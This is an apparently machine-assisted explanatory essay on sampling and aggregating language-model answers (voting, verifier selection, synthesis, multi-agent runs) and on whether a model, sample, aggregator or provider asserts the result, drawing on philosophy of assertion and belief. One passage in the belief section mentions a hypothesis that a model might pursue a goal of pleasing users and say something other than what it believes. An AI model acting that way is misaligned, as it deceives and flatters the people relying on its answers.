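# Whose assertion is an answer aggregated from many AI samples?

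## How one answer is made from many samples

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, generate text partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. Many systems make use of this variation by running the model several times on one question and combining the results into a single answer for the user. They may take a vote, use a scoring program to pick one attempt, or run the model once more to write a new answer based on the earlier attempts. On hard problems, the combined answer is usually more accurate than a single run, and both OpenAI and Google sell products that work roughly this way.

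Combining samples makes it much less clear who, if anyone, has asserted the answer. A person who tells someone that 1001 is not a prime number makes an assertion, because they present it as true and others can hold them to account if it is false. Suppose a system returns the same sentence after combining five attempts, two of which concluded that 1001 is prime. The assertion could belong to the model, one of its runs, the component that combined the attempts, the whole system, the company that offers it to users, or nobody. The system also may not believe the answer, since its own attempts disagree, or may not believe anything.

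There seems to be no published work on exactly these questions. Philosophers have written about whether machines can assert things, about assertions by groups such as committees and companies, and about combining several people's judgments into one. A separate literature covers whether language models have beliefs. An account of aggregated answers has to draw on all of this work, and which parts apply depends largely on how a given system turns many attempts into one answer.

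### Models, samples and answer distributions

A language model is a trained network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To get an answer, a program draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, feeds the longer text back in, and repeats until the answer is complete. The network stays the same during and between runs, and only the draws differ from one run to the next.

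Suppose the text so far is "1001 is", and the network gives a probability of 60% to "not", 30% to "prime" and 10% to "divisible". One run may continue with "not" and another with "prime". Each later token depends on the ones before it, so a small early difference can lead two runs to opposite conclusions. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. At T = 0.5 the three probabilities become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%. As T approaches zero, the program almost always takes the most likely token, which researchers call greedy decoding. Users cannot always turn the randomness down. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers who build on its GPT-6 models, instructs them to remove the temperature setting whenever the model reasons before answering.

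A sample is one complete run of the model on a question, with its reasoning and its final answer. (Papers also say trace, trajectory or rollout.) The answer distribution is the set of probabilities with which the model's samples end in each possible answer. For a question q and an answer a, it adds up the probabilities of all the reasoning texts r that lead there:

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_{r} P(r, a \mid q)$$

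There are too many possible reasoning texts to compute this sum directly, so people estimate it by drawing samples and counting how often each answer comes up.

Here is a small invented case. Someone asks a model whether 1001 is prime and draws five samples.

| Sample | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 1001 = 7 × 143 |
| 2 | no | 1001 = 11 × 91 |
| 3 | yes | none |
| 4 | no | its digits add up to a multiple of 3 |
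| 5 | yes | none |

The right answer is "no", and the factorisations in samples 1 and 2 are correct. Sample 4 reaches the right answer from a false claim. The digits of 1001 add up to 2, so 1001 is not divisible by 3.

An aggregator is any component that turns several samples into one returned answer. Different kinds of aggregator produce different outputs from the five samples above.

### Voting

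The simplest aggregator counts. Self-consistency voting draws several samples, reads off the final answer of each, and returns the answer with the largest count:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

Here n is the number of samples, a_i is the final answer of sample i, and the term inside the sum is 1 when that answer equals a and 0 otherwise. With the five samples above, "no" wins by 3 to 2, so the system returns "no". The count uses only the final answers, so sample 4, with its false remark about digits, has the same weight as a sample with a correct factorisation.

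The method comes from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They reasoned that a hard problem tends to have several routes to its one right answer, whereas mistaken reasoning is less likely to reach the same answer twice. They drew 40 samples per question, and a small program took whatever followed the words "The answer is" as each sample's vote. On GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, Google's PaLM-540B model scored 56.5% with greedy decoding and 74.4% with voting. Wang and colleagues described the result as a "self-ensemble", since it needs only one model and no further training, whereas an ordinary ensemble combines several separately trained models. The method requires final answers from a fixed set so that a program can tell when two of them match, which is hardly ever possible with essays because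 two on the same topic will rarely have identical text.

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model had assigned to the sample's text, adjusted for length. This gave 74.1% on the same test, practically the same as the unweighted vote. The model had assigned similar probabilities to its good and bad solutions, so they concluded that it could not distinguish between them very well.

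A vote estimates the model's most likely answer, so it helps only if that answer is right. For a question with two possible answers and independent samples, if the model is right 60% of the time, a vote of five samples is right about 68% of the time and a vote of 101 about 98%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, those figures fall to 32% and 2%, so voting lowers accuracy. Voting also doesn't help when the model has no basis for choosing an answer. UL2-20B, the smallest model in the 2022 experiments, solved 50.4% of a set of coin-flip puzzles with greedy decoding and 50.5% with voting.

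By the same arithmetic, a model that leans 60 to 40 towards "yes" will still return "no" in about a third of five-sample votes. Five fresh samples could well reverse the 3 to 2 result on 1001, so it is weak evidence even of which way the model leans, let alone of what it believes.

With more samples and newer models, the gains can still be large. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, tested GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for school students. Accuracy rose from 91.8% for single samples to 97.0% for a plain vote over 512 samples. These are averages over 64 repetitions, each using a fresh draw of 512 samples from a pool of 4,096 per problem. Voting over this many samples takes a lot of computation. Raising the accuracy of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, from 68% to 82% on the same competition took 511 extra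 samples per question and 100 million extra tokens.

Their own method, DeepConf, changes who gets to vote. It assigns each sample a confidence score computed from the model's own token probabilities. At each position it takes the k likeliest tokens and calculates

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log P_i(j)$$

where P_i(j) is the probability of the j-th of those tokens. If the model is nearly certain of one token, the others have tiny probabilities, their logarithms are large negative numbers, and the score comes out high. One version averages the score over the last 2,048 tokens of a sample, on the grounds that reasoning often goes wrong near the end. DeepConf then discards the low-scoring samples and lets each remaining sample vote with a weight equal to its score. Keeping only the top 10% of samples brought GPT-OSS-120B to 99.9% on AIME 2025.

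A weighted vote can overturn a plain one. If the two "yes" samples on 1001 have a weight of 12 each and the three "no" samples have a weight of 7 each, "yes" wins by 24 to 21. Weighting can also lower accuracy in practice. On HMMT, another 2025 competition, the same model scored 92.9% with a plain vote and 88.9% with the version that kept the top tenth. Fu and colleagues warn that relying on very few samples risks wrong answers if the model is confidently mistaken. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) refines the weights by using how confidence changes during a sample, and reports an average improvement of 5.4% over plain voting and 1.7% over DeepConf's filtered version.

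### Selection

A selector does not count anything. It scores each sample and returns one of them unchanged. The usual rule, best-of-n, is to draw n samples and return the one with the highest score:

$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_{s_i} \; \mathrm{score}(q, s_i)$$

A selector returns a whole sample s, whereas a vote returns only an answer a. Suppose a selector gives the five samples on 1001 scores of 0.84, 0.91, 0.40, 0.22 and 0.35. The user then receives sample 2 word for word, including both the answer "no" and the factorization 11 × 91. Agreement among the samples doesn't affect the choice, so if sample 3 had scored 0.95, the system would have returned "yes" even though most samples said "no".

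The score often comes from a verifier, a second network trained for the purpose. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) gave an early example in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, for which they created the GSM8K problems. Starting from OpenAI's GPT-3 models, they trained one network to write solutions and had it write 100 for each training problem. They marked each solution as correct or incorrect, then trained a separate network to output the probability that a solution was correct. For each test problem, the system generated 100 solutions and returned the one with the highest probability. This improved results about as much as making the original model 30 times larger would have.

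It is less clear what the verifier's scores measured, and a high score does not necessarily mean that anything has checked the argument. Cobbe and colleagues marked the training solutions only by their final answers, and they acknowledge that some solutions reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. Sample 4, with its false claim about digits, would have counted as correct in the training data. The researchers also found that a large solution-writing network with a small verifier did better than the reverse, and they suspected that the verifier often relied on fairly coarse cues to tell solutions apart.

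More candidates do not always help. Cobbe and colleagues found that, with the smaller of their two main model sizes, results improved up to about 400 solutions per problem and then declined. They attributed the decline to the growing chance that the verifier would rate a wrong solution highly. A selector with many candidates can also return an answer quite untypical of the model, which matters for any view that treats the selector as the real speaker.

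Voting and selection can be combined. In another experiment, Cobbe and colleagues took a majority vote among the solutions that the verifier had ranked highest. *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026) describes a verifier that estimates a sample's correctness token by token as it is generated. One of its experiments turns those estimates into a score for each sample, drops up to three quarters of the samples and takes a weighted vote among the rest. In systems like these, one component filters the samples and another counts the votes.

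### Synthesis

A synthesiser reads the samples and writes a new answer. It is usually another run of a language model, given the original question, the earlier samples and an instruction to produce the best answer it can. Its output is another random draw, from the probabilities the model assigns to texts given the question and all five samples, rather than the result of a rule like the two formulas above. A second run on the same five samples could therefore produce a different answer.

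On 1001, a synthesiser might write, "No, 1001 = 7 × 11 × 13." None of the five samples contains that factorisation. Sample 1 contains the factor 7 and sample 2 the factor 11, and dividing 1001 by both leaves 13, which appears in none of the samples. A synthesiser can also drop the bad argument in sample 4, which a vote cannot do. But it can also adopt a minority answer or introduce a mistake found in none of the samples. Because it doesn't need the answers to match, it can work on essays, computer programs and research reports, where counting would be useless.

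People sometimes slide from this case to a general claim, that an aggregated answer is something no sample ever said. For two of the three designs the claim is wrong. (Take "said" and "stated" here in a thin sense, meaning that the words occur in the text of a run. Whether producing words amounts to asserting anything is a separate matter.)

Under voting, three of the samples contain the winning answer, "no", but none contains the claim that "no" is the system's verdict. The verdict came from the count, and each sample was finished before the count began, without access to the others. The three samples share only that one word. Each gives a different reason, and one of the reasons is false. Under selection, everything the user reads, including the reason, comes from one sample, and the selector adds no words. Under synthesis, a single run reads the five samples, then writes the full answer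 in new wording and presents it as the answer to return.

Each design raises a different puzzle about who is speaking. With a vote, several samples supply the words, but none of them decides which answer wins. With a selector, one sample supplies all the words and something else decides to show them to the user. A synthesiser both writes the answer and decides what the user will see, although it works from material that other runs supplied.

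### Branches that exchange information

In the designs described so far, the samples are generated separately and combined only by the aggregator. Some systems let parallel runs share information while they work. In the 1001 example, the run heading for "yes" in sample 3 might receive "7 × 143" from the run behind sample 1, check the multiplication and switch to "no". All five runs could then answer "no".

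When runs exchange messages, a 5 to 0 result may carry less information than agreement among five separate runs, because four of the five may be repeating what the other one sent them. The calculation above, in which a vote of 101 was right 98% of the time, assumed independent samples and does not apply here. False claims, including the one about the digits, can spread between runs just as well as true ones. The word "sample" also fits less well, because a run that has received messages from other runs answers the question plus those messages. Its answer is no longer a draw from the model's answer distribution for the original question.

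OpenAI's guide to its multi-agent feature for developers describes a working system of this type. A "root agent", the run that receives the user's request, can start further runs called subagents. All use the same model and tools, but each keeps its own working text. The agents can send one another messages, assign further work, wait for results and interrupt one another. The subagents often work on different parts of a task. In the guide's example, three agents review the same change to a computer program, one for errors, one for security problems and one for missing tests. These runs are not samples of one question in the strict sense, although the guide also recommends the feature for trying separate approaches to a single problem. The root agent combines the subagents' results and writes the final response.

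### What OpenAI and Google disclose

Users of commercial systems seldom learn which of these designs produced their answer. OpenAI has been most open about ultra, a setting it introduced in July 2026 with its GPT-5.6 models. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), ultra coordinates "four agents in parallel by default". By the company's figures, ultra gave GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, modest gains over a single agent, raising its score from 88.8% to 91.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, and from 71.2% to 74.3% on SEC-Bench Pro, which tests security research. OpenAI's *The builder’s guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026), published the following month, adds that subagents pass their output to the primary agent "for final synthesis" and that ultra in ChatGPT works this way. The multi-agent feature for developers allows three subagents at a time by default in addition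 to the root agent, which is consistent with the figure of four. That feature is also available with the newer GPT-6.2 models.

The multi-agent feature labels each item of its output with the name of the agent that produced it, so developers can see which run wrote what. OpenAI's sample code passes the user only the text that the root agent has marked as its final answer.

Pro mode is more opaque. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* describes it as applying more "model work" to a request before returning "a single final answer". The guide also says that developers need not ask for several candidate answers, which may hint that the system already generates some, but it does not say so. Nor does it specify the number of runs, or whether the result comes from a vote, a selector, a synthesiser or just one longer run. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models says that pro mode "aggregates the model work performed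 to produce the final answer", but the rest of that sentence shows that this refers to adding up the tokens billed to the customer.

The GPT-6 models also have a pro mode. In ChatGPT, users select it from the list of models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page current in December 2026, describes GPT-6 Pro as "powered by GPT-6 Astra" and notes that the GPT-6.2 update did not bring its own Pro option. Developers select an ordinary model and turn on pro mode as a setting. Both versions probably work the same way. If so, OpenAI presents the same system to the public as a model and to developers as a way of running a model.

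Google's counterpart is Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini models. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*, written for the Gemini 2.5 version, attributes its performance to "parallel thinking techniques" that let Gemini generate many ideas at once, consider them together, and revise or combine them before arriving at the best answer. This sounds most like branches that exchange information, though it would also fit a synthesiser that works in several rounds. Google also used reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to encourage the model to use these longer lines of reasoning, so the model may have learned to do at least part of the combining itself, without a separate program in charge. For the next version, Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, described "advanced parallel reasoning" that explores several hypotheses simultaneously. Neither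 post specifies how many lines of reasoning there are or how conflicts between their results are resolved. The newest version of Deep Think appears to be the one on Google DeepMind's product page *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, from February 2026. Google has since released a newer general model, announced that November by Kavukcuoglu (2026) in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*.

Both companies tend to write as if the model itself answers. Google writes that Gemini generates the ideas and arrives at the best answer, and OpenAI's list of new features says that GPT-5.6 does more work and returns a single final answer. OpenAI describes a test score the same way. In its announcement of GPT-5.6, it credits GPT-5.6 Sol with a record 92.2% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, but the results further down the page list 90.4% for Sol and 92.2% for Sol Ultra, which uses several agents. This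 wording is weak evidence about who is speaking, because product pages aren't written to settle that question and the wording is inconsistent. Elsewhere in the GPT-5.6 guide, pro mode returns the answer, and in the multi-agent guide, the root agent returns it.

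## What it takes to assert something and to believe it

Whether any part of such a system asserts its answer depends on what asserting is. Philosophers disagree about that, but they agree that it takes more than producing a declarative sentence. Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, separated the content of a sentence from the force with which someone utters it. A person who says "If 1001 is prime, then 7 does not divide it" utters the words "1001 is prime" without asserting them. Samples contain plenty of text like this. One might start from the supposition that 1001 is prime, reach a contradiction and end with the answer "no", and the supposition should not count as a claim.

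### Four accounts of assertion

An old idea is that to assert something is to express a belief in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* traces this back at least to Kant. It can't mean that every asserter has the belief, because liars make assertions too. The philosophers Max Black and Donald Davidson suggested instead that asserters represent themselves as believing what they say. This would explain why "1001 is not prime, but I don't believe that" sounds odd, even though both halves could be true. In either version, an asserter has to be the kind of thing that has beliefs, because otherwise it has nothing to express or misrepresent.

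A more demanding account comes from Paul Grice's work on meaning in the 1950s. Adapted to assertion, it holds that a speaker asserts p if there is some hearer for whom the following are true:

1. The speaker intends the utterance to make the hearer believe p.
2. The speaker intends the hearer to recognise that intention.
3. The speaker intends the hearer to believe p at least partly because of that intention.

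An asserter therefore needs intentions and the ability to think about what other people think. The program that counts the votes has no intentions, so it can't assert anything on this account. The account may be too strict even for people, since someone who keeps repeating a denial with no hope of convincing anybody still seems to be asserting it. John Searle dropped the aim of convincing and required only that the speaker intend to be understood, by getting the hearer to recognise that very intention.

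Other philosophers focus less on the speaker's state of mind than on the responsibilities the speaker takes on. For C. S. Peirce, asserting something makes the speaker liable to penalties if it turns out false. Robert Brandom emphasises that asserting a claim obliges the speaker to defend it against legitimate challenges and entitles hearers to claim whatever follows from it. John MacFarlane adds that speakers can sometimes pass the duty to defend a claim on to someone whose testimony they relied on, but can otherwise escape it only by withdrawing the claim.

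These are all called commitment theories, but they require different things of an asserter. Peirce requires that it have something to lose, while Brandom requires that it understand a challenge, give reasons, and withdraw the claim when it can no longer defend it. A company can pay damages for a false statement that none of its employees could defend. A language model can produce a page of reasons for its answer, but it is hard to think of a penalty that would matter to it.

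The last account defines assertion by a rule. Timothy Williamson's version is "One must: assert p only if one knows p." Someone who breaks the rule has still made an assertion, just a bad one, so an asserter need not know anything in particular. The rule only has to apply to it. Philosophers disagree about whether that requires the asserter to understand the rule or only to be open to criticism under it. Rival rules require instead that the claim be true, that the speaker believe it, or that the speaker have good enough grounds for believing it.

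The choice of rule matters for aggregated answers. Williamson argues that it is wrong to tell someone "Your ticket did not win" merely because the odds against it are enormous, since the speaker doesn't know that it lost. He was not discussing votes among samples, but his reasoning applies to them too. If the only ground for an answer is that votes of 101 samples are right 98% of the time, stating it flatly looks a lot like telling the ticket holder that the ticket lost. Under a rule that requires only good grounds, 98% might be enough.

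Recent experiments favour the more lenient rule. Kneer, and separately Reuter and Brössel, found that most participants thought it acceptable to make a well-supported claim that happened to be false. Earlier studies by Turri pointed to a rule that requires truth, but Marsili and Wiegmann found that participants had probably misread the question. Asked what a character "should" say, they answered according to what would achieve the character's aims.

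Lackey's example of a teacher called Stella also bears on systems whose beliefs are in doubt. Stella believes in creationism but recognises that the evidence favours evolution, so she tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. She seems to assert this properly without believing it. If so, an aggregated answer could be a proper assertion even if nothing in the system believes it, provided that something in the system can make assertions at all.

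### Whether chatbots can assert

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for assertion. An asserter's outputs must have a descriptive function, meaning roughly that they are supposed to be true or informative, and the agents it interacts with must be able to sanction it. A pre-trained model, which has only learned to predict text, doesn't meet the first requirement, because its outputs are only supposed to be likely continuations. Further training for "groundedness" or "correctness" may give the outputs a descriptive function, but Butlin and Viebahn conclude that the model still can't assert, because nobody can sanction it.

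People often mark chatbots' answers as bad or switch to a competitor, but Butlin and Viebahn don't count this as sanction. Williams and Bayne (2024) explain why in *Chatting with Bots*. To be open to sanction, an asserter must deal with others who keep track of its credibility, it must be sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility must be bad for it. Users can keep track of a chatbot's reliability, and training on human ratings may make a model sensitive to this. Butlin and Viebahn think that current chatbots fail only the third requirement. They imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. The thermometer responds to its record but doesn't care about it, and it seems silly to say that it asserts the temperature. For a loss of credibility to be bad for a system, the system would probably have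 to be conscious or care about something.

So the conclusion that chatbots don't assert depends almost entirely on the condition that an asserter must have interests. Someone who follows Brandom and takes commitment to be the ability to defend or withdraw a claim has little reason to accept that condition, and will find chatbots much closer to asserting than a thermometer is.

Williams and Bayne think that the question of whether chatbots make assertions has no plain yes or no answer. In favour of chatbot assertion, chatbots are useful largely because they are often informative, they switch between apparently stating facts, asking questions and writing fiction, and they defend, explain and retract what they have said. Anyone who denies that chatbots make assertions should explain why they seem to. There are also four serious objections to chatbot assertion: chatbots may not understand their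 words, may lack beliefs and intentions, may be unable to reason about other minds, and may not stand in the right relation to the norms of assertion. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* goes further and denies, on grounds to do with intention, that the words mean anything.

Williams and Bayne reject two existing compromises. One treats the chatbot as a mouthpiece for a person or company, although it is often unclear which. The other treats the conversation as make-believe, with the chatbot as a prop. They reject the second because it leaves no real difference between a chatbot and a calculator.

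Williams and Bayne's own solution is that the capacity for assertion comes in degrees. A toddler who says "zoo!" when asked what she did today is doing something like what her older brother does when he says that he went to the zoo. But she may only half understand the word, and she has little grasp of what listeners know or of the norms. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion and argue that chatbots do it too, with different strengths and gaps. The thermometer does not qualify, since it can't explain its readings or do anything else with language. Green and Michel, whom Williams and Bayne quote, doubt that it makes sense to call something a speech act "in part, or to some degree".

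The idea of degrees seems right for a single chatbot but is harder to apply to an aggregated answer. Whatever features of assertion a toddler has belong to one child, but in a composite system (the model, its samples, the aggregator and the code that connects them, taken together) they may belong to different parts. When a vote returns "no" on 1001, the count determines the answer, but only a further run of the model could explain or defend it. Complaints go to the provider, the company or person that offers the answers to users. Even if assertion comes in degrees, one still has to ask which of these asserts to some degree.

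Marsili's compromise in *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI* differs from Williams and Bayne's. They work with one capacity that a speaker can have to varying degrees, while Marsili uses several conceptions of assertion and argues that machine utterances satisfy them to different degrees. This would explain why people feel both that language models can assert and that they can't. On this view, who asserts an aggregated answer could depend on which conception of assertion we use.

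### Three roles in speaking

In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) divided the ordinary notion of a speaker into three roles. The animator, or "talking machine", produces the words. The author selects the sentiments and the words that express them. The principal is the person whose position the words establish, whose beliefs they express, and who is committed to their content.

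In casual conversation one person usually fills all three roles. The roles separate when an interpreter translates a politician's speech that a speechwriter drafted. The interpreter is the animator, the speechwriter is the author (with some help from the interpreter, who has to find words in the other language), and the politician is the principal. They also separate in some everyday stories. *Interactive Footing* (2007) applies Goffman's roles to a woman called Ann who repeats a remark that her husband, Don, once made. Ann animates the remark, but Don is its author and the person accountable for it in the story. Ann does more than repeat his words, because she also conveys her own attitude to them.

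Aggregation can split the roles further. When a selector returns sample 2 on 1001, ordinary code puts the text on the user's screen, so the code is the animator. Goffman's author both chooses what to convey and finds the words for it. A synthesiser does both, but under selection or voting the aggregator chooses what to convey and the samples supply the words, so no single component is the author in Goffman's full sense.

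Even a complete log of which program did what would show only where the words came from and why the user received them. It would not identify the principal, the party whose position the words state. Goffman's definition of the principal also combines belief with commitment, but a statement can have one without the other. For example, a press release may bind a firm even if nobody there believes it.

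### Belief and quasi-belief

On a representational account, believing that 1001 is not prime means having an internal state that represents that fact and plays the right part in reasoning and action. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, list five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation. The states must carry information about the world, affect behaviour, support ordinary patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from selection, such as evolution or training.

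Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy all five. One of their main examples is a network that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or any picture of the board. The researchers trained probes, small separate programs that read a network's internal activity, to guess whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. Williams and Bayne cite a more direct test by Marks and Tegmark, who changed the internal activity of two Llama models along a particular direction and made them treat false statements as true.

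Representation isn't enough for belief, however, and repeated sampling makes it unclear where to look for one. Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish lasting representations, which a model would store in its weights (the numbers fixed by training), from temporary ones in its activity during a run. All five runs on 1001 use the same weights, so whatever the model has stored about 1001 is the same for each. But their activity differs, and samples 1 and 3 may briefly represent opposite things. Someone looking for the belief behind the answer "no" could reasonably examine either the weights or the activity, and get different results.

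Interpretationists, such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its sufficiently complex behaviour. They don't require any particular internal state. On the closely related dispositional account, believing something means being disposed to act as if it were true. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence inconclusive on whether AI systems meet these conditions. AI agents that plan, write and test software over many steps are easy to describe in terms of beliefs and goals, but users supply the goals, and each session starts with no memory of earlier ones.

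Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious problem, because slightly rewording a question can greatly change a model's behaviour. The samples on 1001 are arguably worse, since they disagree when the question is exactly the same. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two possible replies. Each session may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs, or the model may have a stable underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and say something different from what it believes. If each sample is a separate agent, three believe that 1001 is not prime and two believe that it is, but what the system as a whole believes remains an open question.

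In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a way to discuss such cases without first settling what belief is. He describes the language models people talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. On his definition, quoted in Congdon (2025), *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, a system quasi-believes something if its behaviour can be suitably interpreted as that of a believer. Interpretationists would call this belief, but Chalmers only stipulates a term and leaves open whether any real belief is present.

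Chalmers admits that it takes little to have a quasi-belief. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map has one about the shape of the apartment. Congdon objects that the term therefore doesn't capture what distinguishes a language model from a simple 1960s chatbot, and that a state that a single instruction can reverse isn't much of a psychological state. Because so little is required, quasi-belief alone can't identify the speaker of an aggregated answer. Sample 3 quasi-believes that 1001 is prime, and the composite system that returns "no" quasi-believes that it isn't. Both attributions are fair, and they contradict each other only if the sample and the system are the same thing.

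### Three tests for a candidate speaker

These accounts lead to three questions that one can ask about the model, a sample, the aggregator, the composite system or the provider:

1. Did it settle the content? It must have determined which answer the user received. Displaying the text is not enough, and neither is composing words that something else might have discarded.
2. Does it hold a matching state? This could be a belief in the answer, on either kind of account, or at least a quasi-belief. Liars and Stella show that something can assert an answer without believing it, so failing here counts against sincerity more than against assertion.
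3. Can it answer for the claim? It should be able to give reasons and withdraw the claim if they fail, and on the stricter view it must also have something to lose. Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, separates sensitivity to norms, which language models have to a sophisticated degree, from the capacity to own a commitment and be accountable for it, which Leighton thinks they lack entirely. A fluent defence of an answer is evidence only of the sensitivity.

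## The view that the model, or one of its samples, is the speaker

The model is the obvious candidate for the speaker. Every sample comes from it, and OpenAI and Google mostly write as if it gives the answer. Nobody seems to have argued in print that a model asserts whatever wins a vote among its samples, but a respectable argument for this view starts from what a large vote measures.

### What a large vote measures

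With more independent samples, luck has less influence on the result. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, proved bounds on how quickly this happens. Let $p_1$ be the probability that a sample ends in the correct answer, $p_2$ to $p_K$ the probabilities of the wrong answers, and $N$ the number of samples. If the correct answer is more probable than each of the wrong ones, then

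$$\Pr(\text{the vote returns a wrong answer}) \le \sum_{k=2}^{K} \exp(-N d_k^2), \qquad d_k = \sqrt{p_1} - \sqrt{p_k}$$

Each term in the sum approaches 0 as N grows, so the chance of a wrong result also approaches 0. If some wrong answer is more probable than the correct one, a second bound shows that the chance of a correct result approaches 0 instead. Correctness only labels one of the answers here, so in general the votes converge on the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is correct.

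An answer with a probability of 0.6 against a single rival wins about 85% of 25-sample votes, and the rival wins the rest. (The bound is cautious and guarantees the leader only 40% here.) If the split is 51 to 49, the leader needs roughly 6,800 samples per vote to win 95% of votes. It needs far fewer when several rivals share the remaining probability. An answer with a probability of 0.4 against ten rivals with 0.06 each wins more than 95% of 25-sample votes, although most samples give a different answer.

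*Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) attributes the accuracy gains from voting to this convergence. If so, voting adds no knowledge and only identifies the answer the model was already most likely to give.

The answer they favour may not be the one in the model's most probable text. Suppose the model can produce only four texts about whether 1001 is prime. One, with a probability of 40%, declares the number prime without giving a reason. The other three, with 20% each, find the factor 7, 11 or 13 and conclude that it is not prime. Adding up the reasoning paths that lead to each answer gives

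$$P(\text{no} \mid q) = 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6 \qquad P(\text{yes} \mid q) = 0.4$$

The most probable text ends in "yes", but the most probable answer is "no", because the probability of "no" is split among three reasoning paths. Wang and colleagues wrote that voting marginalises out the reasoning paths, meaning that it sums over all the paths that lead to each answer.

The difference matters for sharpening, which means making a model's likely outputs even likelier. One simple way to do it is to square the probabilities and rescale them. Squaring the probabilities of the four texts raises "yes" to 57%, whereas squaring those of the two answers raises "no" to 69%. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) argues for sharpening the answers, on the grounds that sharpening whole texts favours likely transcripts over answers with broad support. Its method doesn't need the samples to match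 exactly, so it can also be used for questions with longer answers.

These points make a good case for treating the model as the speaker. A large vote reflects all the ways the model might have reached an answer, while a single sample shows only one. With enough samples, the model's probabilities also determine the result, and the program that counts the votes affects it no more than an official affects an election by reading out the result.

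### Tendencies and acts

One problem is that the answer distribution doesn't belong to the model alone. Nguyen and colleagues assign it to a combination of the model, the reasoning strategy and settings such as temperature. Suppose that in the four-text example the model's first token determines which text it will write. At a temperature of 0.5, the text ending in "yes" rises from 40% to 57% and the other three fall to 14% each, so large votes now converge on "yes" even though the weights haven't changed. A defender of the model view can reply that people's answers also depend on conditions, such as whether they are in a hurry, and still count as theirs. That seems fair, but it means a developer can reverse what the model supposedly asserts by changing the temperature.

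A more serious problem is that the convergence result is about a tendency to give an answer, whereas an assertion is an act that happens at a particular time. Someone who would say that 1001 is not prime if asked has not yet asserted it.

The defender could reply that the model acts through its runs. But then every run is equally the model's act, including the two that answered "yes" in the five-sample case, so the model has asserted both answers. The defender needs a further reason to count only the majority. People can supply that reason themselves. A forgetful man might tell his friends to ask him the same question five times and go by his most frequent answer, which would then be his because he adopted the rule. A model hasn't adopted such a rule. The developer wrote the counting program, and a sample need not contain any sign that other samples exist.

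The problem is worse in ordinary chats, where the system draws only one sample. If a model that would answer "no" in 60% of its runs and "yes" in 40% produces "yes", users will reasonably complain that it gave the wrong answer. But if a model asserts only what most of its runs would conclude, those users are mistaken, because the model asserted "no" even though the screen showed "yes". The same is true when the less probable answer wins a 25-sample vote, which happens 15% of the time.

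*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, an online essay on whether one thing persists through a chatbot conversation, contains a thought experiment that seems to support the model view. A person writes down five possible actions with weights, such as 50% for eating a pizza and 10% for going for a walk. A random sampler picks one, and the person commits to doing it. If it picks the walk, the person who goes walking is still continuous with the one who wrote the list. The essay argues that a model likewise writes a set of options, and whichever one the sampler draws carries the model's intent forward.

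This may show that a random draw can be the model's own. But the walk had a weight of only 10%, so by the same reasoning an improbable sample is as much the model's own as one that agrees with the majority. The person's commitment to the draw roughly resembles what happens within a run, where each token goes back into the text and shapes everything after it. Nothing similar happens in a vote, because no run continues from the result. The thought experiment therefore fits a single run much better than it fits the model behind many runs.

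### Chalmers on what users talk to

Chalmers, whose notion of quasi-belief leaves open whether a system really believes anything, also asks which entity has the quasi-beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, set out his five criteria for the thing users talk to:

- It should process the inputs and produce the outputs that it seems to.
- It should persist through the conversation.
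- Its apparent beliefs and desires should be coherent.
- The beliefs and desires that a theory assigns to it should be the ones it appears to have.
- It should be a single unified system.

Beckmann and Butlin report three reasons why Chalmers thinks the model doesn't qualify. A model is an abstract mathematical function, which could exist without any computer running it. It doesn't change during a conversation. And even when computers run it, its behaviour varies so much between contexts that no coherent set of beliefs and desires fits it. The first reason also applies to assertion, since an abstract function can't do anything. The last is, if anything, stronger for aggregated answers, because the samples on 1001 disagree even though they share the same context.

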